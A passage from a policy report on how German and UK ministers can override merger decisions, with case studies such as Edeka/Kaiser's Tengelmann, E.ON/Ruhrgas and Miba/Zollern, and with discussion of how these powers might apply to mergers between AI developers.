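The Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf hears appeals against the minister's decision. It can check whether she followed the procedure, established the facts properly and relied on a reason that Section 42 allows. It may not review her assessment of the general economic situation and its development. In the DNA case, the court could ask whether the ministry had any evidence that the merged company would catch more orders, but it could not replace the ministry's view of where the biotechnology industry was heading with its own.

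Companies whose application fails can appeal. It is harder to decide who should be able to challenge an authorisation, since the merging companies and the minister are content with it. The takeover of a supermarket chain in 2015 and 2016 showed why this matters.

### Edeka and Kaiser's Tengelmann

In October 2014 Edeka, Germany's largest food retailer, agreed to buy about 450 Kaiser's Tengelmann supermarkets from the Tengelmann group. The chain was losing money and employed roughly 16,000 people. Its stores were mainly in Berlin, the Munich area and North Rhine-Westphalia.

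The Federal Cartel Office prohibited the purchase in the spring of 2015. Four large groups already dominated German food retailing, and the office found that shoppers in many districts would lose one of their few remaining alternatives. Food manufacturers would also have had one fewer buyer. Edeka and Tengelmann applied for an authorisation in late April, arguing mainly that the takeover would save jobs.

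The Monopolies Commission advised against it in August. It doubted that the takeover would do much for employment overall, because Edeka would have reasons to cut jobs where its stores and offices overlapped with the new ones. Rewe, a rival bidder and the second-largest supermarket group, said it was willing to take over the chain and keep the staff.

Sigmar Gabriel, the economics minister, authorised the takeover in March 2016 on the grounds that it would preserve jobs and employees' rights. Before the deal could go ahead, Edeka had to sign collective agreements with the trade unions to protect nearly all the jobs for at least five years. During that time, it also could not hand the stores to independent shopkeepers, who run many Edeka stores and whose employees often have no collective agreement or works council. Daniel Zimmer, the chairman of the Monopolies Commission, resigned in protest.

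Rewe and two other competitors, Norma and Markant, appealed. On 12 July 2016 the Düsseldorf court issued an interim order suspending the authorisation until it could decide the appeals. The court made clear that it considered the authorisation unlawful, for reasons that went well beyond a technical mistake.

The court's finding of apparent bias attracted the most attention. Gabriel had spoken privately with the heads of Edeka and Tengelmann in December 2015, when he was close to a decision. The court found that the other parties had not known about the talks and that the ministry's file did not properly record them. Rewe was a party to the proceedings and had a competing offer, so it had good reason to wonder whether the minister was still open to persuasion. The court needed to find only that a reasonable party could doubt Gabriel's impartiality, not that he was in fact biased. Gabriel rejected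 the accusation, said that the court had some facts wrong, and pointed out that he had talked to Rewe as well.

The court also criticised the substance of the decision, and these objections would have put the authorisation in doubt even if every meeting had been fully recorded. Gabriel had concentrated on the jobs at Kaiser's Tengelmann and had not properly examined how many jobs might disappear elsewhere in the Edeka group. The conditions did little to prevent such cuts. The court further held that preserving collective employee rights was not a public interest that could justify the merger.

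This part of the case is the most useful for anyone writing an override for AI, because it shows how easily a minister can count a benefit where the companies point to it and miss a loss elsewhere. For example, a merger might bring a careless laboratory under the control of a careful one, while the engineers who disliked the new safety rules left to start another company. A minister who examined only the merged company would record an improvement in safety, even though safety overall might not have improved.

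The ministry and the merging companies took the case to the Federal Court of Justice, but the dispute ended before the court ruled. Norma and Markant withdrew their appeals in the autumn. The former chancellor Gerhard Schröder mediated between Edeka and Rewe, and Rewe agreed to withdraw its appeal in return for the chance to buy more than 60 of the stores, most of them in Berlin. It withdrew in December 2016, and Edeka took over the remaining stores at the turn of the year.

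The settlement probably saved many jobs that would have been lost if the chain had collapsed, but it was an awkward way to end a case about the public interest. Nobody was left to pursue an appeal, so the Düsseldorf court never gave a final judgment, and an authorisation it had called unlawful took effect. Shoppers had no part in the negotiations. Rewe, which had gone to court to stop a competitor from growing, was one of the main beneficiaries and received some of the chain's stores.

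### The changes of 2017 and the bill of 2026

The ninth amendment to the Competition Act, in June 2017, introduced the six-month limit, the duty to give separate reasons for departing from the Monopolies Commission's recommendation, and the ministry's duty to publish guidelines for its procedure. Before then, the law only said that the minister should decide within four months. Gabriel took more than ten months to decide on the Edeka application. Under the new rule, it would have failed automatically before he authorised it, even with the longest possible extension.

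The same amendment made it much harder for third parties to appeal. Before 2017, a competitor could appeal if it had taken part in the proceedings and the authorisation affected its economic interests. Now it must claim that the authorisation violates its own legal rights. Losing customers to a stronger rival does not normally violate a company's rights, so Rewe probably could not have appealed under the new rule.

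The change had a reasonable justification, because a competitor could use an appeal to hold up a deal and then demand something for withdrawing, much as Rewe did. But Rewe's appeal also led a court to examine Gabriel's private talks and his evidence on jobs. When Parliament took away competitors' bargaining power, it removed most of this outside scrutiny, because a minister and two companies that agree on a bad authorisation will not ask a court to overturn it.

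The government has since come to a similar view. On 14 August 2026 it sent the Bundesrat, the upper house, a bill for a twelfth amendment that leaves Section 42 unchanged but deletes the restriction on third-party appeals. An effect on a competitor's economic interests would again be enough for it to appeal. The government argues that courts must be able to review these decisions effectively because an authorisation permits a merger that the Federal Cartel Office has expressly found harmful. It adds that companies seldom apply for authorisations, but that most authorisations have a large effect on the market concerned.

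The bill would also let parties take competition cases from the Düsseldorf court to the Federal Court of Justice without first obtaining permission. At present they usually have to fight for permission, which the government says can take about as long as the appeal itself. A dispute like the one over Kaiser's Tengelmann would therefore be more likely to end with a ruling from the highest court, unless the parties settled first, which the bill would not prevent.

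Another provision may make the restored right harder to use. A competitor that takes part in the proceedings only because of its economic interests would have no right to see the ministry's file, although the ministry could choose to show it. The government wants to avoid long arguments over business secrets. But if another minister held private talks with the applicants, a competitor would struggle to learn about them before the decision. A duty to tell all parties about every such meeting would solve that without opening the whole file.

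The Bundestag first debated the bill on 24 September 2026. Jeglinski (2026) reported in *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle* on 14 October that experts at a parliamentary hearing had disagreed about the reform. Parliament does not appear to have passed the bill yet, so the 2017 restriction still applies.

### The limit for large AI companies

A merger between two of the largest AI companies would almost certainly never reach the German minister. Under the EU Merger Regulation, only the European Commission reviews mergers above certain turnover thresholds, and member states may not apply their own competition law to them. Section 42 is part of German competition law, so the minister could not use it to authorise a merger the Commission had prohibited, though the companies could challenge the prohibition in the EU courts.

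A merger meets the main threshold for EU review if the companies have a combined worldwide turnover of more than €5 billion and at least two of them each have an EU turnover of more than €250 million. A second set of thresholds catches some smaller mergers that affect at least three member states. Neither set applies if every company involved earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state. Edeka's takeover was therefore a German case despite Edeka's large turnover, as both chains sold nearly all their groceries in Germany. Large AI companies sell across Europe, so they could not use this exception.

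The planned merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom shows how firm the limit is. The German and French governments both supported it as a way to compete with a much larger Chinese manufacturer. The Commission prohibited it in February 2019, and neither government could override the decision. Later that month, the two economics ministers proposed considering a right of appeal to the Council, where the member states' governments meet, so that it might override the Commission in some cases. The EU has not adopted the idea.

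Article 21(4) of the Merger Regulation still lets member states take appropriate measures on large mergers to protect legitimate interests that the Commission's competition review does not cover. The article names three such interests: public security, media plurality and the prudential rules that keep banks and insurers sound. A government that wants to rely on another interest must first notify the Commission, which has 25 working days to decide whether to recognise it.

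EU law leaves national governments a limited override to block large mergers but none to permit them. If the Commission clears the purchase of an AI developer, Germany might still block it or attach conditions on grounds of public security. But Article 21(4) does not let Germany allow a merger that the Commission has prohibited, even one that would have made AI safer.

Calling a concern "public security" is not enough to justify a government's intervention in a merger. In 2021 Hungary vetoed the sale of a Dutch insurer's Hungarian business to an Austrian group, citing its national interests. The Commission, which had cleared the merger, doubted that the veto protected a legitimate interest and found in 2022 that Hungary had broken Article 21. A government worried about a dangerous buyer acquiring an AI developer could more plausibly invoke public security than Hungary could over insurance.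 It would still need evidence of a real and serious threat, and its measures would have to be proportionate.

The German authorisation could matter more for young AI companies, which may be worth billions before they have much turnover. Suppose a software group pays €2 billion for a laboratory that has just begun to sell its models. The laboratory's EU turnover is far below €250 million, so the Commission would not normally review the purchase. German law has a separate test for such deals, which applies if the price exceeds €400 million and the company being bought has substantial operations in Germany.

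The 2026 bill would extend that test to companies likely to develop substantial operations in Germany, generally within two years. According to Mondaq's *German Merger Control Amendments*, the government cited the Federal Cartel Office's inability to review Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI as a reason for the change. If the office gains the power to prohibit more AI deals, the minister will also be able to authorise more of them. Germany could still ask the Commission to take over such a case, but the minister could then no longer authorise the deal.

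Section 42 covers only mergers, so it does not help AI developers that want to pause together and remain separate companies. Germany had a similar ministerial power over cartels but abolished it. Even if Germany restored that power, Article 101 of the EU Treaty would still apply to any agreement that affected trade between member states, and a pause among frontier developers would almost certainly affect that trade.

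## Whether the German authorisations delivered what was promised

Companies have asked the German economics minister to authorise a prohibited merger at least 23 times since 1973, and ministers have agreed ten times. Oliver Budzinski and Annika Stöhr, economists at Ilmenau University of Technology, examined the results and concluded that most of the promised benefits either did not materialise or did not depend on the merger. Their evidence has gaps, but it is strong enough that the burden of proof should fall on anyone who promises a public benefit from market power.

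### Twenty-three applications

*Die Ministererlaubnis als Element der deutschen Wettbewerbsordnung* (Budzinski and Stöhr 2018) lists the first 22 applications. The table adds Miba/Zollern, the 2019 bearings case.

| Outcome | Applications | Monopolies Commission's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised without conditions | 3 | For 2, against 1 |
| Authorised in part | 1 | For a smaller part |
| Authorised with conditions | 6 | For 1, against 5 |
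| Refused | 6 | Against all 6 |
| Withdrawn | 7 | Against 4, no opinion yet on 3 |

Ministers have allowed six mergers that the commission opposed, and have never refused one that it supported. In the earliest case, in 1974, the federal government itself wanted to combine the oil companies VEBA and Gelsenberg. The minister decided without waiting for the commission's opinion, and the commission wrote a critical one afterwards on its own initiative. Since then, eleven applicants have continued their applications after a negative opinion, and five have succeeded. Since 2017, ministers have had to justify departing from the commission's advice, but the minister still departed from it in Miba/Zollern, the first case the duty covered.

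Applications have become less common, with fourteen in the first 17 years and only nine since. Ministers reversed eight of the 187 merger prohibitions issued up to the end of 2014, according to *Warum die Ministererlaubnis trotzdem richtig ist* (Fugger, Gössl and Wambach, 2016). No authorisation appears to have followed Miba/Zollern. *Energieversorgungssicherheit als Gemeinwohl* (Budzinski and Stöhr, 2023) still called it the latest case, and Schmittmann's count of ten authorisations also ends in 2019. An application that failed after May 2023 could be missing from both sources.

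### Which benefits arrived

Stöhr and Budzinski (2019), in *Ex-post Analyse der Ministererlaubnis-Fälle*, reviewed the first 22 cases. Nine had ended in an authorisation, so they could check the promises only for those. For each benefit that had persuaded the minister, they asked whether it materialised and, if so, whether the merger caused it. Some of their answers were a clear yes or no, while others were tentative.

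| Promised benefit | Mergers | Did it arrive? | Did the merger bring it about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure energy supply | VEBA/Gelsenberg, VEBA/BP, E.ON/Ruhrgas | Yes | No |
| Cheap energy | The same energy mergers | No | – |
| Number of jobs | Babcock/Artos, IBH/WIBAU, Edeka/Kaiser's Tengelmann | No | – |
| Quality of jobs | Edeka/Kaiser's Tengelmann | Yes | No |
| Skilled teams and their know-how | Thyssen/Hüller-Hille | Probably | Probably |
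| Airbus work in private hands, with lower subsidies | Daimler-Benz/MBB | Probably not | – |
| Ability to compete abroad | Daimler-Benz/MBB | Yes | Yes |
| University medicine and research | Greifswald/Wolgast hospitals | Yes | Yes |

Promises to protect the number of jobs had the worst results. In 1981 the minister let the machinery maker IBH take over WIBAU, a struggling company in the same industry. It was the only case in which the Monopolies Commission accepted an argument about jobs. The merged company soon went bankrupt, along with the private bank that had financed it, and managers stood trial for fraud and false accounting. Budzinski and Stöhr expect mergers generally to eliminate jobs where staff overlap, and the commission expected the same in the Edeka case.

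The clearest success was the Greifswald university hospital's takeover of a district hospital in nearby Wolgast. The Greifswald hospital kept its status as a university hospital and continued its research in community medicine. The commission had supported the merger, and it is not obvious that competition between hospitals would have achieved the same aim.

Budzinski and Stöhr (2019), in *Der Ministererlaubnis-Fall Miba/Zollern*, conclude that most of the promised benefits either did not arrive or did not require the merger. They have also written that only the Greifswald merger achieved its aims, but this is harsher than their own assessments of the mergers. They also find that the Thyssen merger probably kept a team of specialists together and that the Daimler-Benz merger helped Airbus to prevent a Boeing monopoly. A fairer summary would be one clear success and two partial ones out of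 nine.

### What the study cannot show

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a merger. Edeka's takeover is easier to judge than most of the older cases, because Rewe's competing offer suggests that the jobs did not depend on Edeka. In those cases, it is less clear whether a factory would have closed or found another buyer without the merger.

Nine mergers in more than forty years also support few generalisations. All the evidence on energy supply comes from three linked deals, since VEBA later became part of E.ON, and all the evidence on medical research comes from one hospital. Budzinski and Stöhr chose the answers themselves and already doubted on theoretical grounds that market power helps growth or employment, so other economists might have answered differently. They acknowledge in a footnote that even the case for the Greifswald merger is open to dispute.

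The two questions also leave out how much each merger harmed customers. That harm can outweigh the public benefits even when a merger delivers everything its owners promised.

### E.ON and Ruhrgas

E.ON, one of Germany's two leading electricity companies, set out to buy Ruhrgas, the country's largest gas importer. Ruhrgas imported gas from Russia, Norway, the Netherlands and Britain, and owned about 5% of the Russian producer Gazprom. The Federal Cartel Office prohibited the takeover in 2002 because it would strengthen dominant positions in both gas and electricity.

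E.ON argued that Germany would have to import more gas from outside Europe as European production fell, and that Ruhrgas needed more financial backing to secure those supplies. Two economists wrote reports for E.ON supporting its case. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker expected the merger to bring closer cooperation with Russian companies and politicians, which would help if unrest in the Gulf interrupted energy supplies. Hans-Werner Sinn argued that in a crisis the government could more easily direct a powerful company run from Germany.

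The Monopolies Commission found no sign that Germany's gas supply was in danger. It wanted the country to buy from a wider range of suppliers and criticised Weizsäcker's focus on Russia. One member dissented and accepted the supply argument. The economics minister, Werner Müller, had been a manager at VEBA, so he left the decision to his state secretary, Alfred Tacke. Tacke authorised the takeover in July 2002. He argued that Germany had a "vital interest" in a working Russian gas industry and that the merger would help finance it.

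The conditions dealt with competition more than with supply. E.ON had to sell businesses and shareholdings, and the companies had to introduce a gas release programme, under which a dominant supplier must offer some of its gas to others. Budzinski and Stöhr report no condition that required Ruhrgas to buy from more countries.

Opponents appealed, and the Düsseldorf court suspended the authorisation because of serious procedural errors. The ministry held another hearing and adjusted the conditions slightly in September, but kept its reasoning. The dispute ended in an out-of-court settlement, so no court gave a final ruling on the authorisation. The later dispute over Edeka also ended in an out-of-court settlement.

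Russia's share of Germany's gas imports rose from about 40% in 2000 to 55.2% in 2020, while total imports grew. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, most of the Russian gas stopped coming. The ministry had counted the close relationship as a benefit, but it had become the main threat to supply. Budzinski and Stöhr call the authorisation a mistake in hindsight. They argue that a dominant importer has reasons to sign long contracts with a few suppliers, whereas competing importers would probably have spread their purchases more widely.

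It is harder to say how much the merger contributed. Russia's share was already rising before 2002, and the paper relied on fragmentary price and volume data. German governments wanted a partnership with Russia and might have pursued it through several importers. Germany also got through the crisis without major supply failures. But the authorisation looks bad given what the ministry knew in 2002, because the ministry accepted a remedy for a shortage that nobody had shown to be likely and set aside a warning about depending on Russia.

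In a 1992 review, the ministry concluded that security of supply had turned out to matter very little in the two earlier energy cases. E.ON still cited those cases as precedents, and the ministry accepted the security-of-supply argument a third time. If a safety argument persuaded a minister to let two AI developers merge, later applicants would probably reuse it, whether or not anyone had checked the result of the first merger.

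### Miba and Zollern

The 2019 case concerned plain bearings, which support rotating shafts in engines and other machines. The Austrian company Miba and the German company Zollern wanted to combine their bearing businesses in a joint venture. The economics minister, Peter Altmaier, authorised it on 19 August against the Monopolies Commission's advice.

The German government explained Altmaier's reasons for the authorisation to members of parliament in *Umstände der Ministererlaubnis im Verfahren Miba/Zollern*. Altmaier rejected the argument about jobs because the companies had not shown that Zollern's bearing business would close without the merger. He accepted that the joint venture would secure knowledge and innovation for Germany's move to renewable energy. Miba coated its bearings by sputtering, which deposits a very thin layer of material in a vacuum, and Zollern used electroplating.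 The joint venture was supposed to combine the two methods in new coatings. The government said this would happen only if both companies put all their bearing know-how into the joint venture.

Much of this benefit lay in the future. When the members asked what share of the companies' bearings went into renewable energy, the government could give no figure, because the companies still had to develop the relevant products. The government also did not explain in its answer why two independent companies could not have run a joint research project, though it referred the members to the full decision. Altmaier accepted the Federal Cartel Office's findings, as a minister must, but still gave the harm to competition little weight.

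The companies had to invest €50 million in the joint venture within five years. The Monopolies Commission had concluded that the claimed benefits did not outweigh the harm. According to the members' questions, it also objected that the investment duty was too vague and broke the rule against continuous supervision of companies' conduct. These two objections are hard to meet at once, because if officials made the duty more precise by naming projects and requiring annual reports, they would have to supervise the companies more closely.

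It is unclear what the joint venture achieved. In April 2023 a regional newspaper, the *Braunschweiger Zeitung*, asked in a headline where the millions for the bearing maker Zollern BHW had gone. The following month, Budzinski and Stöhr noted growing doubts about the promised benefits. The five years ended in August 2024, but no public account has been found of whether the companies spent the money or developed the coatings. Even proof that they had invested €50 million would not show that they had developed anything useful for wind turbines.

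### Who should decide, and on what grounds

Budzinski and Stöhr would keep an override but change most of it. They would remove two grounds from Section 42, benefits to the economy as a whole and the companies' strength abroad, because they think competition serves growth, jobs and exports better than market power does. Only an overriding public interest would remain as a ground. In their view, a democracy may choose to accept a less efficient market for the sake of another goal, provided that it knows what it is giving up.

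The companies would have to prove four things:

1. The goal serves the public at large and not just particular interests.
2. Effective competition hinders or prevents it.
3. Market power would achieve it better than competition does.
4. The benefit outweighs the harm, and no measure that restricts competition less would achieve as much.

The third requirement would probably be the hardest for AI developers to meet. Two developers seeking to merge might show fairly easily that racing each other makes them cut safety tests short. But they would also have to show that the merged company would test more carefully, when it could just as well use its freedom from competition to save money on testing.

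The authors also want someone other than the minister to decide. In 2018 Budzinski and Stöhr considered three alternatives:

- **Parliament** is harder to lobby than one person, but its members might trade their votes on a merger for support on something else. They would also struggle to decide on time.
- **The Monopolies Commission** has the expertise but does not want the power.
- **A court** is fairly hard to lobby and has experience of weighing interests, although its judges may know little economics.

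By 2023 they preferred a court, where the commission's opinion would stand unless the companies disproved it. They had also discussed a power to forbid mergers that the Federal Cartel Office had cleared. This would have given Germany a general blocking override, which the party Die Linke had proposed after the Ruhrgas takeover.

That takeover explains much of their distrust of ministers. Müller returned to the energy industry in 2003. Tacke followed in 2004, joining a company that Budzinski and Stöhr describe as an E.ON subsidiary, where Müller chaired the supervisory board. These moves made the 2002 decision much harder to trust, though they do not prove that either man had a later job in mind at the time.

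Fugger and colleagues defended the minister's power in March 2016, shortly before the Edeka authorisation. One of them, Achim Wambach, later chaired the Monopolies Commission. They argued that politics will influence some merger decisions under any law, so it is better to give it a separate, visible procedure. At EU level, the commissioners decide merger cases together, and political considerations may affect the result without anyone acknowledging them. In Germany, the Federal Cartel Office can consider only competition, and a minister has to answer for any exception. They also pointed out that ministers had rarely made exceptions.

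This is a good argument for a visible override, but it does little to show that the promised benefits are delivered. Fugger and colleagues themselves doubted that giving up competition is a good way to create jobs or encourage research. It is also harder to hold a minister responsible for a benefit that is due years later. Altmaier, for example, left office in 2021, well before the deadline for the €50 million.

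A court would not solve everything either, since judges have no special claim to decide how much competition a country should give up for safety. Dividing the decision might work better. A court or an expert body could decide whether the companies had proved the benefit they claimed, and a minister could then decide whether that benefit was worth the harm to competition.

### Testing a claim about safety

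In a 1992 case about two agricultural companies, the Monopolies Commission summarised what it expects of a claimed benefit. The benefit must go beyond the merging companies, carry great weight and be provable. The government must also have considered every way of achieving it that would leave competition intact. The German cases suggest a further requirement, that someone must be able to check the benefit later.

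Suppose two AI developers ask to merge and promise to test their models for longer before release. To show that the benefit is real, they would have to say how long they test now and which dangers the extra testing would probably reveal. They would also have to explain why they could not test for longer, or develop a common test, as separate companies. If a third developer released a similar model in the meantime, the merged company's delay might reduce the danger very little.

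Checking whether a merger authorised to reduce AI risk had worked would be harder than counting jobs, because nobody can count the disasters it prevented. The gas cases had the same problem, because supply was secure both before and after the mergers.

Officials would therefore need to choose measures they can observe, such as how many weeks each test lasted and which models the company held back. They would also have to record these before the merger, since a company that already tests for ten weeks adds nothing by promising ten. Someone would have to publish the comparison on a fixed date. No German authority does this systematically for ministerial authorisations.

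## How a UK minister can intervene in a merger

A UK minister can take over a merger case while the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK competition authority, is still examining it, whereas a German minister can authorise a merger only after the Federal Cartel Office has prohibited it. The UK minister can then block a merger that does not harm competition, or allow one that does. The *Enterprise Act 2002* limits her to a list of public-interest grounds, which does not include AI risk. But she can add a ground quickly and open a case on it before Parliament has voted.

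### The intervention notice

The minister starts the process by issuing an intervention notice under Section 42. She only has to believe that a public-interest ground may be relevant to the merger, and doesn't need evidence that the merger would do harm. The culture secretary handles media mergers, and the business secretary has handled most of the others. Before issuing a notice, the minister usually writes to the companies to say she is "minded to" intervene, and considers their replies. She can issue only one notice for each merger.

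The minister can use Section 42 only for mergers that the CMA could review. Since January 2025, the CMA has normally been able to review a merger if the company being bought has a UK turnover above £100 million, or if the merger gives the two companies at least a quarter of the supply of some product. Another test covers purchases by some very large companies, and special rules cover certain media businesses. These tests suit established industries better than AI. If a billionaire with no other business in Britain bought an AI laboratory with £20 million of UK sales, the minister could not use Section 42, even if the buyer was dangerous.

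Companies do not have to report a merger to the CMA, and some complete the deal without reporting it first. The authorities then normally have four months to act from the date the deal became public. In 2019 the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court, held that the culture secretary had missed this deadline for a Saudi investor's purchase of shares in the companies behind the *Evening Standard* and the *Independent*.

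### The first reports and the minister's choice

The CMA reports to the minister by a date the minister sets. It decides whether the law covers the merger, whether the merger may substantially reduce competition, and whether benefits to customers would outweigh that reduction. It also decides whether undertakings, which are legally binding promises from the companies, could deal with the loss of competition.

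If the notice names a media ground, the communications regulator Ofcom writes a separate report on that ground. For any other ground, the CMA summarises what government departments and outsiders have told it, and may add its own advice. In defence cases, the Ministry of Defence supplied most of the expertise. An AI case would have no equivalent of Ofcom's report. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, could send the CMA its views, but nobody would be legally required to produce an expert assessment of the danger.

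The minister must accept the CMA's findings on competition, which she then weighs against the public-interest ground in her notice. The law treats a substantial loss of competition as contrary to the public interest unless a relevant ground justifies it, so the same power can serve as both a permissive and a blocking override.

The minister can let the merger proceed, accept undertakings, or refer it to the CMA for a second, deeper investigation. If she concludes that no public-interest ground is relevant after all, the case goes back to the CMA as an ordinary merger.

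### The second phase and the final decision

A group of independent CMA panel members conducts the second investigation. It normally has 24 weeks, which it can extend by up to eight. The group examines both competition and the public interest, and recommends remedies if it finds a problem. The minister then has 30 days to publish her decision. She can prohibit the merger, require changes or let it through.

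| Report | What the minister must accept | What she may reject |
|---|---|---|
| CMA, first phase | Whether the law covers the merger, and whether it may harm competition | Any advice on the public interest |
| Ofcom, first phase, media cases only | Nothing | Its advice on the media grounds |
| CMA, second phase | Whether the law covers the merger, and whether it harms competition | Its view of the public interest and its proposed remedies |

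The division resembles the German one, since neither minister may treat a merger as better for competition than the authority found. If the German minister fails to decide, the companies' application fails. In the UK the public-interest case lapses instead, so a minister cannot stop a merger by not deciding.

Anyone aggrieved by a decision normally has four weeks to ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to review it. The tribunal applies the principles of judicial review, so it checks whether the minister understood the law, followed a fair procedure and reached a decision that a reasonable minister could reach, but it does not reweigh the public interest. Competitors do not have to show that the decision violated their own rights, whereas in Germany they have had to since 2017.

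Ministers describe their role in these cases as quasi-judicial, meaning they must decide on the evidence and treat the parties fairly. Private meetings like those that damaged the Edeka authorisation would be just as risky for a UK minister.

### The list of grounds

Section 58 lists the public-interest grounds that a minister may use, called specified considerations. They do not include saving jobs or helping British companies to compete abroad, so arguments that dominated several German cases are not grounds for intervention in the UK.

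| Ground | In the list since | Position now |
|---|---|---|
| National security | The original Act | Removed in January 2022, when a separate law took over |
| Media: accurate news, free expression, plurality of views and owners, and the range and standards of broadcasting | December 2003 | The ground used in every recent notice |
| Stability of the UK financial system | October 2008 | One known use, for Lloyds TSB's takeover of HBOS |
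| Capability to combat public health emergencies and reduce their effects | June 2020 | No known use |

In June 2020, the first media grounds in the *Enterprise Act 2002* still referred to newspapers. Notices in 2026 use the wider term "news media", which reflects where people now get their news.

A merger of the two imaginary companies that screen DNA orders for dangerous viruses might fit the current list of grounds, but a merger of two model developers would be much harder to fit. The screening companies could argue that their merger would help Britain combat public health emergencies. A minister might accept that, although stopping a virus from being made prevents an emergency and the ground refers to combating one. A new AI ground should therefore mention prevention expressly.

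### How a minister could add AI risk

The minister can add, change or remove a public-interest ground by order, which is secondary legislation and needs no new Act. She must lay the order before Parliament, and it lapses unless both Houses approve it within 28 days after it is made. This period excludes days when Parliament is dissolved or suspended, or when both Houses are away for more than four days. Members can approve or reject an order but cannot amend it, and they very rarely reject one.

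Section 42 lets the minister intervene on a ground that is not yet on the list if she thinks it should be, without waiting for the order that adds it. Her notice must then include a timetable for adding the ground, and she must do what she can to have it approved as soon as practicable. The order can apply to cases already under way, so she can write a ground with a particular merger in mind.

Parliament must also approve the new ground within 24 weeks of the notice, or the minister must disregard that ground. If she has already referred the merger on that ground alone, the CMA must cancel the reference.

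Until Parliament approves a ground, the minister can use it against a merger but not in favour of one. If a buyer who rejects safety testing tried to take over a large AI developer, the minister could name AI risk in the notice, wait for the CMA's report and refer the takeover for a second investigation before either House had voted. If two developers wanted to merge to stop racing each other, and the CMA found that the merger would harm competition, she could not yet use AI risk to justify the harm. She could postpone her decision while Parliament considered the order, but only within the 24 weeks and only if approval in that time was realistic.

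This is a sensible way to divide the risk. An investigation that turns out to be unjustified takes up the companies' time and money and sometimes ends the deal, but a merger that a minister wrongly allows may be impossible to undo.

The procedure is now in use for a deal between Sky and ITV, Britain's largest commercial broadcaster. In July 2026 ITV agreed to sell Sky its television channels and streaming service for £1.6 billion. Section 58 protects a wide range of high-quality broadcasting, but it does not cover programmes watched on demand. informitv's *Sky acquisition of ITV faces scrutiny* (2026) reports that the culture department was concerned that the merged company might offer fewer free programmes on ITV's streaming service or start charging for them. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, therefore told the companies in October that she was minded to rely on a ground that was not yet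 in the law.

The Culture Secretary went ahead with her intervention in Sky's £1.6bn ITV deal in early November (Manfredi, *UK Culture Secretary Issues Public Interest Intervention Notice*, 4 November 2026). According to LBC's *Culture Secretary formally intervenes in Sky's £1.6bn ITV deal*, she promised legislation to extend the broadcasting ground to on-demand programmes, and asked Ofcom and the CMA to report by 27 January 2027. Parliament would have until about late April to approve the change. The notice also relies on established media grounds, so the case could continue even if the extension failed.

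Extending an existing ground to streaming is a smaller step than adding a new one for AI risk. A new ground would not by itself bring small laboratories within the CMA's jurisdiction, but the minister can change the turnover and share-of-supply tests by separate orders. In July 2020 the government used this power to cut the turnover threshold for AI companies to £1 million, though the lower threshold ended when national security moved to a separate law in 2022. Parliament would probably have to pass an Act to give the AI Security Institute a formal reporting role, as it did for Ofcom with the Communications Act 2003.

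### What happened after ministers intervened

We found no official tally of notices by ground and outcome. The table gives some of the main cases. Fox's bid for Sky went through a parallel procedure that let a UK minister protect interests such as media plurality in mergers under European Commission review.

| Started | Merger | Ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | BSkyB's purchase of 17.9% of ITV | Media | The minister ordered BSkyB to cut its stake below 7.5% because of the harm to competition |
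| 2008 | Lloyds TSB and HBOS | Financial stability | Cleared after the first phase |
| 2017 | Hytera and Sepura, makers of emergency-service radios | National security | Undertakings |
| 2017 | 21st Century Fox and Sky | Media | The minister would have allowed it if Fox sold Sky News, but Comcast bought Sky instead |
| 2018 | Trinity Mirror and the Express newspapers | Media | Cleared |
| 2019 | Advent and Cobham | National security | Undertakings |
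| 2021 | Nvidia and Arm | National security | Referred, then abandoned |
| 2023 | RedBird IMI and the Telegraph | Media | Abandoned |
| 2026 | The *Daily Mail*'s owner and the Telegraph | Media | Abandoned during the first phase |
| 2026 | Sky and ITV | Media | Undecided |

Defence cases usually ended in undertakings. No minister appears to have used the Act to prohibit an entire merger. That makes the power look milder than it is, because companies often withdraw when they expect a long investigation or a bad result.

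Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm is the closest of these cases to AI. Arm, based in Cambridge, designs processors that many competing chipmakers use, and Nvidia already dominated the market for AI chips. The government referred the deal in November 2021 on both competition and national-security grounds. Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022, when it also faced a lawsuit from the US Federal Trade Commission, so the British notice was only part of the pressure.

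Companies may also make promises to avoid a notice. In August 2026 Nandy decided not to intervene in Paramount's $110 billion takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery after Paramount gave binding commitments on its UK channels. *UK clears Paramount's stalled $110B Warner Bros. Discovery takeover* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that Paramount agreed to keep Channel 5 News editorially independent of CBS News and CNN and to send the government a compliance report every year. Most of the commitments last five years. Because Nandy did not issue a notice, a count of notices would leave out this case.

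### Cobham and its security undertakings

In 2019 Advent International, an American private equity firm, agreed to buy the British aerospace company Cobham for about £4 billion. Cobham was best known for its in-flight refuelling equipment and also held sensitive contracts with the UK government. That September the business secretary, Andrea Leadsom, issued a notice on national-security grounds, and the CMA passed on the Ministry of Defence's concerns.

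The competition question was easy, since Advent was not a rival defence manufacturer. The government worried about protecting classified information and keeping the armed forces supplied. A new owner might, for example, let foreign staff see secret work or close a small production line that the forces depended on.

Leadsom accepted undertakings in December without a second investigation. Advent and Cobham had to keep protecting sensitive government information and supplying services under existing contracts. They also had to give the government advance notice of any plan to sell all or part of the business. Advent made further promises about jobs, research spending and a British headquarters, but these went beyond the national-security ground.

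Advent soon began to break Cobham up, and in 2021 it sold the division that made the refuelling equipment to the engineering group Eaton for about $2.8 billion. Advent had promised to warn the government about a sale but had not promised to keep the company together, so the sale did not by itself breach the undertakings. The break-up disappointed critics who had expected the deal to preserve Cobham as a British defence company, but Leadsom had no ground to demand that.

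A similar set of promises for an AI developer might require it to guard its model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, and to warn the government before selling them. These promises would reduce the risk of theft but would not make the company test its models. A minister who wanted safety tests would have to ask for them and find someone to judge the results. UK law makes that easier than German law, which forbids continuous supervision. Paramount's annual reports show that a British minister can ask for regular evidence.

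### The Telegraph and the cost of waiting

Ministers used this procedure on two bids for the Telegraph newspapers in three years. They never reached a final decision on either, but the procedure affected both.

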